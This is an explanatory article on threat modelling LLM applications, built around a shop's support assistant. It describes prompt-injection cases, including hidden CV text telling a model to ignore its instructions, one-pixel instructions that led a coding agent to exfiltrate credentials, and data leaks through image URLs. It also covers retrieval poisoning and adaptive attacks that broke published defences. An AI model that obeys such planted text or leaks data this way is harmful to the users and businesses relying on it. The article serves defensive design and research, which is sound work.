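# Design-phase security questions for LLM applications: containing prompt injection, vetting retrieval sources and detecting model drift

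## The three problems and why they are settled at design time

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. An LLM application is the ordinary software around such a model. It sends text to the model, uses the output, and often calls other programs as a result. Examples include customer-service assistants, coding tools, and search engines that answer in full sentences.

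LLM applications have three problems that conventional software has only in milder forms. Hostile text can redirect the model. The documents the application retrieves may be wrong, or an attacker may have planted them. The model's behaviour may also change without any change to the application's code.

An online shop's support assistant is exposed to all three problems. It reads customers' emails, fetches help pages, order records and supplier websites, drafts replies, and can issue refunds. An email could contain text meant to trigger a refund the shop doesn't owe. A supplier's page could contain a false product notice. The company that hosts the model could replace it over a weekend.

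### How text becomes an action

Before the model answers, the application assembles a context window, the text given to the model. For a refund query, a shop's software might start with the developer's instructions (tone, refund rules and a description of the available tools), then add the customer's email, the order record and a few passages from the help pages. Short labels mark where each part begins and whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the tokens that follow, one at a time.

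The model can only produce text, but the code around it can act on that text, as the blogger chasepd explains in *Prompt injection is overrated*. The developer's instructions set a strict format for requests. When the model's output matches that format, the surrounding code extracts the tool's name and the values, then runs the corresponding function. For example, the shop's model might output the name of the refund tool, an order number and an amount of 60 euros, and the shop's code would pass these to the payment system. This is called a tool call, and its result goes back into the context window as more text, from which the model continues. An agent is an application in which the model chooses a series of such calls.

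The payment system receives a well-formed request from the shop's own software, with no record of which sentence in the context window caused it.

### Prompt injection, and why it has no parameterised query

Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the intent of its developer or user. It is direct when an attacker types it to the model, and indirect when it arrives in content the application reads, such as an email or a web page.

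In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C illustrates indirect prompt injection with a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs against the job's requirements. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV, invisible to human readers, that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has steered the system with no access to it beyond sending in a CV. A CV is untrusted content, meaning text that someone without authority over the system could have written or altered. Much of what the shop's assistant reads is also untrusted.

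David C disputes a comparison that many web developers make between prompt injection and SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and SQL injection has been around for nearly 30 years. It works when a program builds a query by inserting whatever a visitor typed. If a visitor enters a fragment of SQL where the form asks for an order number, the database may execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program gives the database a command containing a placeholder, and supplies the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value. Because the database has already fixed the command, it treats the text as a value to look up, whatever the text contains.

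A database processes instructions and data differently, so a defence can enforce the separation. A context window has no such separation, because the model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Detectors, special training and labels that mark some text as "data" are all added on top of a mechanism that doesn't make this distinction, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

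The post instead proposes a comparison with the "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. For instance, a customer cannot issue refunds but can write to the shop's assistant, which can issue them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that a team should reduce both the likelihood and the impact of a successful attack. If the remaining risk is still too high, the job may be unsuitable for a language model. Containment is design that limits the damage once an injection has succeeded.

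Developers train models to give some labels more authority than others, and that training might in principle have created a real boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested for one in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they then gave it text whose style and label disagreed, its classifications followed the style. In one conversation run through the open model gpt-oss-20b, text that sounded like the model's own reasoning but sat inside user labels was classified as reasoning with 85% probability and as user text with 2%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least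 confusion to 70% where it found the most.

In the same experiments, standard injections hidden in a web page succeeded 0–2% of the time against every model but one. Attacks that the researchers built around the weakness succeeded 56–70% of the time. A low success rate for standard injections is poor evidence that adaptive attacks, whose designers know the defence they have to beat, will also fail.

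People who defend LLM applications largely agree that prompt injection remains unsolved. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says it is not a problem one solves and moves on from. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that the researcher Ariel Fogel called it an "unresolved problem".

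### How large the danger is

The best-known attempt to rank the risks is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists many development teams use as a checklist. Prompt injection is in first place again in the third version, released in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
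| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs) | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing and money) | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

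Earlier versions were based only on practitioners' votes. According to the security company ReversingLabs, this time the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers that found 6,639 of them detailed enough to sort. The votes kept three-quarters of the weight and the incidents got one quarter, because the project's leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to outweigh the votes.

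The two measures disagree badly about the top entry, prompt injection. *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), a RockCyber post by Rock Lambros, who co-led the list, ranks it twelfth on incident counts alone, which would have kept it out of the top ten. Lambros also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 for the overall agreement between the vote and the incident record, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be anywhere from none to moderate. The project's leaders also speak of hundreds of practitioners weighing in, while Lambros describes the expert side of the comparison as a survey of roughly 29.

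Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the gap: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this the "defense effect", according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The explanation is plausible, but these data cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if the problem were rare.

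Lambros explains the low count differently. Vulnerability databases record a specific flaw in a specific version of a product, but an injection has no version number and usually no patch, and often no vendor agrees that anything broke. If Lambros is right, attacks may well succeed without being recorded, whereas OWASP's explanation is that they mostly fail. Both could be partly true, so the low count does not prove that a team's defences work.

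Scans of the public web give more direct evidence, at least of attempts. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion URLs and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page per hundred thousand URLs. Most of the injections used a few recurring templates, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Some targeted customer-support agents. In 5,200 controlled trials on 13 models, the compliance rate was at most 8%, among smaller models reading plain text. Google searched a large web archive and found mostly pranks, attempts to win favourable mentions from AI assistants, and notices meant to keep AI agents away. The malicious injections it found were crude, though detections of them rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither scan could include private email, which makes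 up most of what the shop's assistant processes.

Prompt injection may be overrated, as chasepd argues. On this view, most of the harm that people blame on it is a failure of ordinary access control. If a car dealer's assistant agrees to sell a car for one dollar, the sale goes through because the purchasing system accepts the price the model sends, when it could have looked up the right one. Anyone who called that system directly could get the same price without a model. Similarly, an assistant can hand one user another user's data only if it runs with access to everybody's records, when it should have the permissions of the person asking.

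This diagnosis of those cases seems right, and the remedy of putting firm limits in ordinary code is much the same as the NCSC's and OWASP's. It is weaker against the confused deputy. Suppose a member of the shop's staff, who may read orders and send email, asks the assistant to compare a supplier's web page with the open orders and email a summary to a colleague. If hidden text on the page gets the model to send the summary somewhere else, every call still passes every permission check, because the model is using the staff member's permissions for the attacker's purpose. chasepd allows for something close to this, conceding that injection matters where a model has wide powers and acts out of the user's sight. That exception described a minority of applications when most were chat windows, but it describes agents rather well.

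People who sell defences do have an interest in the ranking. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, points out that Steve Wilson, the list's other co-lead, is chief AI officer at a security company. Excessive agency, now third, is the entry that depends least on whom one trusts, because Invicti finds the vote and the incident record agree most clearly there. The exact rank of prompt injection matters less to a design team than it might seem, because limits on what a model can reach are useful wherever it ranks.

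### Retrieval and the documents behind an answer

A model has no information about the shop's returns policy unless someone supplies it. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates this by fetching documents relevant to a question and placing them in the context window so the model can answer from them.

Beforehand, software cuts the documents into passages and runs each through an embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers (an embedding) such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The passages and their numbers go into a searchable store, the retrieval index. When a question arrives, the software embeds that too, measures how close it lies to every stored passage, and copies the top few into the context window. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows:

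similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a question about refund times has the embedding (3, 4). The shop's refund page, at (6, 8), points in the same direction, so it scores 1. A supplier's page on refunds, at (4, 3), scores 24/25, or 0.96. A page about gift wrapping, at (5, 0), scores 0.6. If the application takes the top two pages, it includes the supplier's page along with the shop's.

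That calculation does not take into account who wrote a passage or whether it is true. An attacker can therefore plant or alter a document so that the system retrieves it and bases its answer on it. Such a poisoned document need not contain any instruction. For example, a filter that looks for commands would not catch a page that falsely gives the returns period as 90 days. A page that was accurate when written but is now out of date has the same effect, even without an attacker.

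### Three kinds of change

Suppose the shop's staff used to correct one draft reply in twenty and now correct one in eight, although nobody has changed the code. The cause could be model drift, which means the model behaves differently, perhaps because its host has updated it. It could be input drift, a change in what users and sources send in. After Christmas, for example, many emails are from people returning gifts without an order number. Or the document collection could have changed, because someone rewrote the returns page and cut a sentence the answers depended on.

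These problems look identical from the outside but need different repairs. Going back to an older model won't fix a badly edited help page. Teams usually tell the problems apart with a regression suite, a fixed set of test cases that they rerun to see whether behaviour has got worse. If the emails and retrieved passages in the suite are unchanged and the score falls by more than its normal variation, the team has reason to suspect the model. This works only if the team saved the test cases and baseline results while the application was working well. Tracing a particular bad reply also requires a record of the model version and the passages behind it, which the team can't recover later if the application didn't store it.

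### Four questions to ask before any code exists

Security engineers make these decisions by threat modelling. A threat model is a written account of what a system protects, who might attack it and how, and what the team does about it. Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard threat modelling textbook, reduces it to four questions. The first is "What are we working on?" The other three ask, in order, what could go wrong, how the team will deal with it, and whether the team did that work well.

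For the support assistant, the answer to the first question is a drawing of every source that feeds the context window and every tool the model can call. Answers to the second would include an email that triggers a refund, a false supplier page that ends up in a reply, and a model update that makes the assistant more generous than the policy allows. Answers to the third might be a refund limit in the payment code, a rule about which sites may enter the index, and a regression suite. Answering the fourth question, which teams tend to skip, requires tests that could fail.

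A team can ask these questions at any time, but some of the answers become hard to change. Rewording the instructions or changing the number of passages to retrieve takes an afternoon, while changing permissions can take much longer. If the assistant starts with one account that has full access to orders, refunds and email, each later feature will rely on that account, and splitting it up means finding and retesting all of them. An application that puts customer email and refund tools in the same context window needs a partial rewrite before it can keep them apart, and the known architectures for doing so assume the separation from the start. The choice of model host determines whether the team can keep a fixed version of the model or must accept the host's update schedule, and it becomes harder to reverse as contracts, privacy reviews and test results come to depend on it.

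Larry Maccherone, a software founder interviewed by ReversingLabs, argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it afresh on every run. He thinks teams should focus on detecting failures quickly and adapting to them. He has a point about approval, but a refund limit works even when nobody foresaw the behaviour it blocks, and detecting failures quickly depends on logs and baselines that teams have to plan beforehand.

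David C's main reason for urgency is the history of SQL injection. By the time those attacks peaked, around 2010, much of the web already relied on databases and few sites had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins, even though the flaw had a known fix.

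## Mapping where untrusted text enters and what it can reach

Teams usually answer Shostack's first question, "What are we working on?", with a data-flow diagram. Its boxes represent outside people and systems, processes that act on data, and data stores. Arrows show data moving between them. The team then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts of the system that different parties control. According to *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026), these diagrams need no new symbols for a language model.

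In *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, the security consultant GTKlondike drew a diagram with only four elements: outside sources of text, the model, the functions it can call, and private data. A boundary separates the model from each of the other three. The boundary between the model and outside sources works in both directions. An outsider's text can shape the model's output, so GTKlondike treats that output as untrusted too. In the shop's case, a refund request from the model deserves no more trust than the email that came before it.

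### Drawing the map in four steps

The team starts by listing every source of text that can enter the context window. Most people remember what the user types and what the application retrieves, but more easily forget the file name of an attachment, the words in a photograph, the results and error messages that tools return, and the notes an application saves from earlier conversations. Tool descriptions, which tell the model what each tool does, also enter the context window, and an outside vendor may have written them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that, besides the direct and indirect routes, an injection can persist in stored memory or be passed on through a tool's output.

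Next, the team identifies everyone who can write to each source, since one record can have several writers. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) describes an application that joins several fields of a user's account, including the username and balance, into one text with line breaks between them. A user who can type a line break into one field can add a made-up field after it, and the model may read the forged value as genuine. In the shop, a customer could end a gift message with a new line giving the order total as 900 euros. Removing line breaks is only a partial defense, because a model interprets text loosely and may still accept the forgery.

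The third step is to list what the model's output can reach. This includes tools, but a plain reply can also carry data out. Suppose a draft contains an image whose web address ends with a customer's order number. When a browser displays the draft, it requests the image from that address, so whoever runs the server receives the order number without anyone clicking anything. The map should also show human approval points, as Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends, to distinguish actions that wait for a person from those that don't.

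Finally, the team draws a path from each source to each consequence and looks for anything that would stop an attack along the way. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers three measures for this. The reachable surface is everything the agent can read, change or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible once the controls are working. The maximum completed effect is the worst thing the agent can finish before someone or something else has to make a separate decision. As OpenAI notes of a similar case, approving a message before it goes out doesn't undo the reading of a sensitive record or block other routes by which the data could leave. The maximum completed effect of an assistant that drafts replies but cannot send them may therefore be larger than it looks.

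### The support assistant's map

In its first design, the shop's assistant handles 2,000 emails a day. For each one, the software puts the developer's instructions, the email and any saved notes about the customer into a single context window. The model can then call tools to look up an order, retrieve a help or supplier page, draft a reply, issue a refund, and save a note. A member of staff reads each draft before sending it, but refunds go straight to the payment system. The order tool can open any customer's order, because people often write from a different address than the one they ordered with.

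| Source | Who can write to it | Private data it exposes | Actions within reach of planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | Anyone with an email address | The sender's name, address and complaint | A refund, or a lookup of someone else's order |
| Attachments, with their file names and any words in photos | Anyone with an email address | Receipts and parts of card numbers | The same, through text that staff may never notice |
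| Order record | The shop's software, but the customer fills in the name, gift message and delivery note | Home address and purchase history | A refund based on a forged detail |
| Help pages | Shop staff and the agency that runs the website | None | A wrong policy in many replies, and refunds that follow it |
| Supplier websites | The supplier, its contractors, anyone who breaks in, and reviewers if the page shows reviews | None | A false notice in a reply, or a page request that carries order data out |
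| Saved notes | The assistant, working from earlier emails, so anyone who has ever written in | Past complaints and refunds | Any action, weeks after the attack |
| Tool descriptions and results | The shop's developers, and the courier that supplies parcel tracking | Delivery address and status | Wrong values in a later tool call |

The last column lists only the most likely paths. In this design, text from any of the seven sources could trigger any of the five actions, for a total of 35 paths, because all of it shares one context window and one set of tools. The entry "none" for supplier websites means only that the page itself contains no private data. The model may still read it alongside an order record that does.

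The most surprising row is probably the saved notes. If a customer's email contains a planted sentence and the model copies it into a note, the customer's sentence comes back next month with a label that makes it look internal. The shop's developers might miss this because they think of the notes as the shop's own data, since its software wrote them.

### Three rules for reading the map

Thirty-five paths are a lot to review in a meeting, so people have proposed shorter tests. The best known is the "lethal trifecta" from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). An attacker can easily steal data from a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no private data to steal, no way to give the system instructions, or no way to get the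 data out.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, among them ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. In one case, a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub supplied all three ingredients. It could read public issues that anyone can write, open private code, and publish changes where an attacker could see them. A later case, in Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2025), is closer to the shop's supplier pages. The security company PromptArmor put instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that posed as an integration guide. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by directing a browser agent to a malicious site.

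The shop's assistant has the whole trifecta. The test takes about a minute to apply, but it covers only data theft. An email that triggers an undeserved refund doesn't send data out, so a design could avoid the trifecta and still lose the shop money. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges this gap and welcomes a rule from Meta that addresses it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session:

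- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a payment or a database entry. An agent that needs all three must either start a new session with an empty context window or work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta took the idea from the developers of the Chromium browser, whose guidelines have told them since 2019 to pick no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

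If the shop allows only B and C, the assistant could read emails only from trusted senders, which would make it useless for customer support. If the shop allows only A and C, the assistant couldn't access order records or the payment system, so it would be little more than a public question-and-answer page. That leaves A and B, where the assistant reads strangers' emails and customers' orders but a person confirms every refund and reply. Meta also permits a one-way switch within a session, so the assistant could read supplier pages first and then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens an order.

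The rule permits A and C together because B covers sensitive systems as well as private data. An agent without B can read strangers' text and act on it, but it can change only things that don't matter much, such as files in a test environment. The shop's payment system is clearly sensitive, so a team that gave its assistant a refund tool and counted it only as C would be misreading the rule.

The rule still has gaps. Meta says it doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answer, and that a person may approve a warning without reading it. Starting a new session also gives no protection if the application then loads a note saved from an earlier one. And the rule only counts properties, so it treats an assistant that can refund 5 euros the same as one that can refund 5,000.

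The third rule, which David C recommends in the NCSC post, is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The shop wouldn't let a stranger operate its refund tool, so a model that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't operate it either. Brauchler had reached much the same position in 2024, advising designers to treat the model itself as a potential attacker and withhold anything they wouldn't give an attacker.

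A context window usually has several writers. The cautious way to apply the rule is to keep only the rights that all of them share:

rights(model) = rights(writer 1) ∩ rights(writer 2) ∩ …

A customer may see their own order and ask for a refund, but a supplier may not see any orders. If the assistant reads a customer's email and a supplier's page together, it keeps only the rights that both parties have, so it can't access orders. This is safe, but the assistant then can't check whether the kettle in a supplier's recall notice is the one the customer bought, which is the kind of question a support desk gets.

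The privilege-drop rule depends on correctly identifying who wrote each piece of text. It fails if a sender address is forged, or if a staff member forwards a customer's email and the software records the staff member as the author. It also doesn't stop false statements, because text needs no privileges to mislead a reader. If a supplier's page wrongly says that a product is safe for infants, all three rules would allow that claim into the draft.

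For this shop, the privilege-drop rule is the most useful of the three because it can be applied to each row of the table, while the other two apply to the design as a whole. It also takes the most work to follow. It might make sense to use the trifecta first to check quickly for a problem, then the Rule of Two to choose the general design, and finally the privilege-drop rule to decide how to handle each tool.

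### Assets, forbidden actions and rare failures

None of these rules helps a team decide which path to close first. For that decision, Microsoft's 2026 guidance on threat modelling for AI systems advises teams to start with what they want to protect before they think about attacks. Its list of assets includes data, users' safety, their trust in the system, and the integrity of instructions, context and the agent's actions. Microsoft finds that teams tend to under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, although failures there do the most lasting damage. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by the Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), also argues for an approach centred on assets.

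The team uses the assets to work out what the system must never do. The shop's list might say that the assistant never refunds more than the customer paid, never sends a refund to a different card, and never shows one customer another's address. The first two rules are easy to enforce because ordinary code can compare two numbers. The third is harder because an address can appear anywhere in a paragraph. A rule such as "never mislead a customer" has no mechanical check, so the team should acknowledge that it is only an aim.

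Microsoft also treats prompt assembly as a security boundary. The code that assembles the prompt fetches passages, shortens them, adds labels and saves some of the result for later, and each step may drop the information about who wrote the text. The saved note in the shop's map is one example. Summaries can cause the same problem. If the software asks a model to condense a long email thread and then passes on only the summary, a customer's demand can reappear as a neutral statement that the shop has agreed to a refund. Microsoft reports that many teams see failures more often in such gaps between components than at the obvious boundaries. The practical remedy at the mapping stage is to draw every transformation as its own box and check that its output still identifies the author.

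Traditional risk management ranks threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft argues that this breaks down at scale. If a failure happens once in a million interactions and a service handles five million a day, it happens five times a day:

5,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 5

The shop is much smaller, at 2,000 emails a day, and would expect the same failure once in 500 days. Over a year of 730,000 emails, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − e^(−0.73), or about 52%. How much this matters depends on the failure. The shop can tolerate a mistaken 60-euro refund every 500 days, but a single leak of the customer database might close the business.

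Those sums hold only if failures occur at random, and attackers don't behave randomly. Suppose a certain wording gets past the assistant once in a thousand attempts. Ordinary customers may never use it, but someone who sends it a thousand times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can reuse whatever variation worked.

Microsoft instead recommends prioritizing threats by impact and using likelihood to choose the response, so a severe threat gets attention even if it is rare. People can handle rare threats through escalation and review, but frequent ones need automated controls because no one can carefully review five hundred cases a day. This is good advice against wishful thinking, but several of the shop's threats are severe, and a small team can't use impact alone to decide which of them to work on this month.

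### What STRIDE still catches

The classic method for finding threats on a data-flow diagram is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised in 1999. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst considers which of the six could occur at each element of the diagram.

Most of the STRIDE categories apply to the shop unchanged. Someone can forge a customer's address (spoofing) or alter a help page (tampering). If the payment log doesn't record which email led to a refund, a dishonest customer can deny having asked for it (repudiation). The order tool can reveal another customer's purchases (information disclosure), and a flood of long emails can run up the bill for the model (denial of service). A customer who gets the model to issue refunds has gained a power they shouldn't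 have (elevation of privilege). A team that skipped STRIDE because its application contains a language model would miss flaws that have nothing to do with the model.

STRIDE's categories describe the loss of a security property, usually because somebody attacked it. They fit poorly when nobody has attacked anything, yet the assistant can still invent a 90-day returns period and staff can approve it because the drafts are usually right. It is also hard to say what counts as a fix, since a model has no equivalent of the parameterised query. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that a team can offer only statistical assurances with wide uncertainty.

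Shostack responds by keeping STRIDE for the whole system and adding a second list, PHANTOM-B, for the parts that involve the model. The name stands for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. He intends these items to start discussion rather than serve as categories, so a team needn't argue about where a threat belongs. In the shop's case, over-reliance would bring up staff who approve drafts without reading them. Shostack deliberately leaves defences off the list because they change faster than the threats.

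Other researchers extend STRIDE itself. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a category for threats specific to AI agents and uses models that read images to find threats in diagrams automatically. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, adapt the six categories to AI systems and report that assessing one chatbot this way cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to 15%. This single sandboxed case can't show whether plain STRIDE would have led to the same repairs.

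*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a better picture of how such methods perform in practice. The researchers applied three methods designed with generative AI in mind to a real company's system, which resembles the shop's. It reads customers' emails and attached PDFs and produces market reports, with 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. The three methods found different threats, and all gave limited support for some risks, particularly those from the software supply chain and from how people use the system. The researchers measured coverage against OWASP's list, so the result shows how well each method reproduces that list, which isn't quite the same as how well it finds real flaws. They call STRIDE insufficient for these systems, but didn't run the plain version on this one for comparison.

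Still, the gaps match rows that a team could easily leave off its map: the courier's tool descriptions and the staff member who clicks "send". Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also cite earlier work in which written descriptions of a system and its threats were sometimes more useful than the diagram for checking whether an analysis was complete, so a written description seems worth keeping alongside the diagram.

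Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, address how a small team can choose among severe threats. They began with a data-flow diagram of a healthcare assistant and a STRIDE analysis of each element. They then built an attack–defence tree for each of three possible attacker goals, such as leaking patients' records. Each tree has the goal at the top, followed by the preconditions an attacker must meet and then the attack itself, with defences attached to the steps they make harder. Some steps are alternatives, some must all succeed, and some must happen in order.

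One goal for someone attacking the shop would be a refund that nobody is owed. The attacker must first get planted text into the context window through an email, an attachment, an order field or a saved note. The model must then call the refund tool, and the payment system must accept the call. A filter on incoming email makes only one of these four routes harder to use, but all four pass through the payment system, so a check there affects every route.

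Nagaraja and Bahsi found the same pattern in the healthcare assistant, where conventional break-ins, attacks on the model and manipulated prompts often combined in a few dominant paths with shared choke points. They ranked the paths with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use to rate flaws by factors such as attack complexity and required privileges. The scores are less reliable than the trees because the researchers had to assume values for steps involving the model that had no published vulnerability. They also cite earlier work showing that CVSS scores barely differ between attacks on language models when each attack is rated separately. A team can draw the tree without the scores and still see which steps every path has in common.

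## Deciding how much to rely on filters, prompts and model training

Every path in the shop's attack tree depends on the model acting on the planted text. A team therefore needs to decide which attacks it can assume the model will resist.

Microsoft divides its defences against indirect prompt injection into deterministic and probabilistic ones. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. For example, payment code can reject any refund above the price paid. Prompts, filters and model training are probabilistic defences, which make attacks less likely to succeed but don't stop all of them.

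### Marking and screening outside text

The cheapest defence is a sentence in the developer's instructions telling the model not to obey anything in the customer's email. Microsoft's spotlighting adds a visible change to the email itself, so that the model can tell which text the sentence refers to. It has three modes:

- Delimiting puts a random marker before and after the outside text. A customer who can't guess the marker can't fake the end of the email.
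- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words. "My kettle arrived broken" becomes "My^kettle^arrived^broken", so every part of the text shows where it came from.
- Encoding rewrites the text in a scheme such as base64, which turns "My kettle" into "TXkga2V0dGxl". The model has to decode it before use.

None of these modes requires training, and a developer could add one in an afternoon. Microsoft notes that they differ in how well they work and how much they disturb the task. Encoding emails would be a poor choice for the shop if the model sometimes decoded an order number wrongly. Every mode still depends on the model following one instruction about how to treat the rest of its context window.

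A classifier is separate from the main model and usually much smaller. It is trained on examples of injections and harmless text, then gives each new text a score. If the score passes a threshold, the application blocks the text or sends it to a person. The same method can screen outputs, such as a draft reply or a proposed tool call. Microsoft trains its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. Microsoft has also developed TaskTracker, which looks for signs of injection in the main model's internal activity instead of the text.

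The threshold matters because nearly all of the shop's email is harmless. Suppose one of the 2,000 daily emails contains an injection, and the classifier catches 90% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless mail. It will flag about 21 emails a day, and roughly one in 23 flagged emails will be an attack. Staff can read that many, but if the software deletes them instead, about 20 customers a day get no answer.

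Two more elaborate detectors look for the effect of an injection. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and gives it the incoming text at the same time. If the model doesn't repeat the word, something in the text has probably changed what the model is doing. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the material. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the material, since the user's request was in only one.

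### Training the model itself

Developers can also use instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches the model to rank instructions by source, typically with the developer first, the user second, and web pages and tool results last. They collect conversations in which these sources conflict and reward answers that follow the higher-ranked one. In the shop's case, the model should then follow the refund rules over a customer's demand and give a supplier's page no authority. The ranking is only a learned tendency, though, and Ye and colleagues' experiments showed how easily a text's style can override its label.

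Adversarial training uses actual injections. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe several ways to do it. One records what the model does when it reads a clean document, then trains it to do the same when the document contains an injection. Another shows it pairs of answers, one obedient to the user and one hijacked, and trains it to prefer the first. A third uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts whole tasks and receives a reward:

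reward = U × (1 − A)

U is 1 if the agent finished the user's task and 0 if it didn't. A is 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's task. So the agent earns the reward only if it finishes the user's task and ignores the injection. Refusing to continue earns nothing, which is important because an assistant that stops whenever an email looks odd is safe but useless.

Even so, this training can make an agent worse at ordinary work. He and colleagues hardened two small open models and then gave them clean tasks, with no attack present. Qwen3-4B completed 62% of them before training and 49% or 54% after the first kind of training, depending on which collection of injections the researchers used. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40% to about 16%. Reinforcement learning usually lowered scores less, but still left Llama-3.1-8B at 30% or lower. A comparison of defences should therefore include the score on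 clean tasks as well as the attack success rate.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of published defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences, each with a method chosen to suit it. For most of the 12, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

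Their automated attacks all ran in a loop in which software proposed texts, tried them against the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to produce better texts. One version used reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the texts. Another kept a population of texts and had a language model alter the most promising ones. A third used the target's internal calculations, which requires full access to the model. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

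Ten of the 12 defences deal at least partly with prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by origin | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injected examples | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injections | 96% |
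| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The other two defences, which target users who try to get harmful answers for themselves, failed 98% and 100% of the time.

Attacks succeeded much less often in fixed tests. On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks, the benchmark's own injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching. Meta SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark.

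Fixed test sets made these defences look stronger than they were because the injections had been written earlier, against other models, and did not adapt to the defence. Developers had often trained or tuned their defences on similar examples, so a good score could mean only that a defence recognised attacks similar to those used to develop it. Some developers had also run automated attacks, but these were usually general-purpose, used little computing power and were not adjusted for the defence. Nasr and colleagues point out that research on image classifiers went through the same cycle a decade earlier, when simple variations of known attacks kept breaking defences published at leading conferences.

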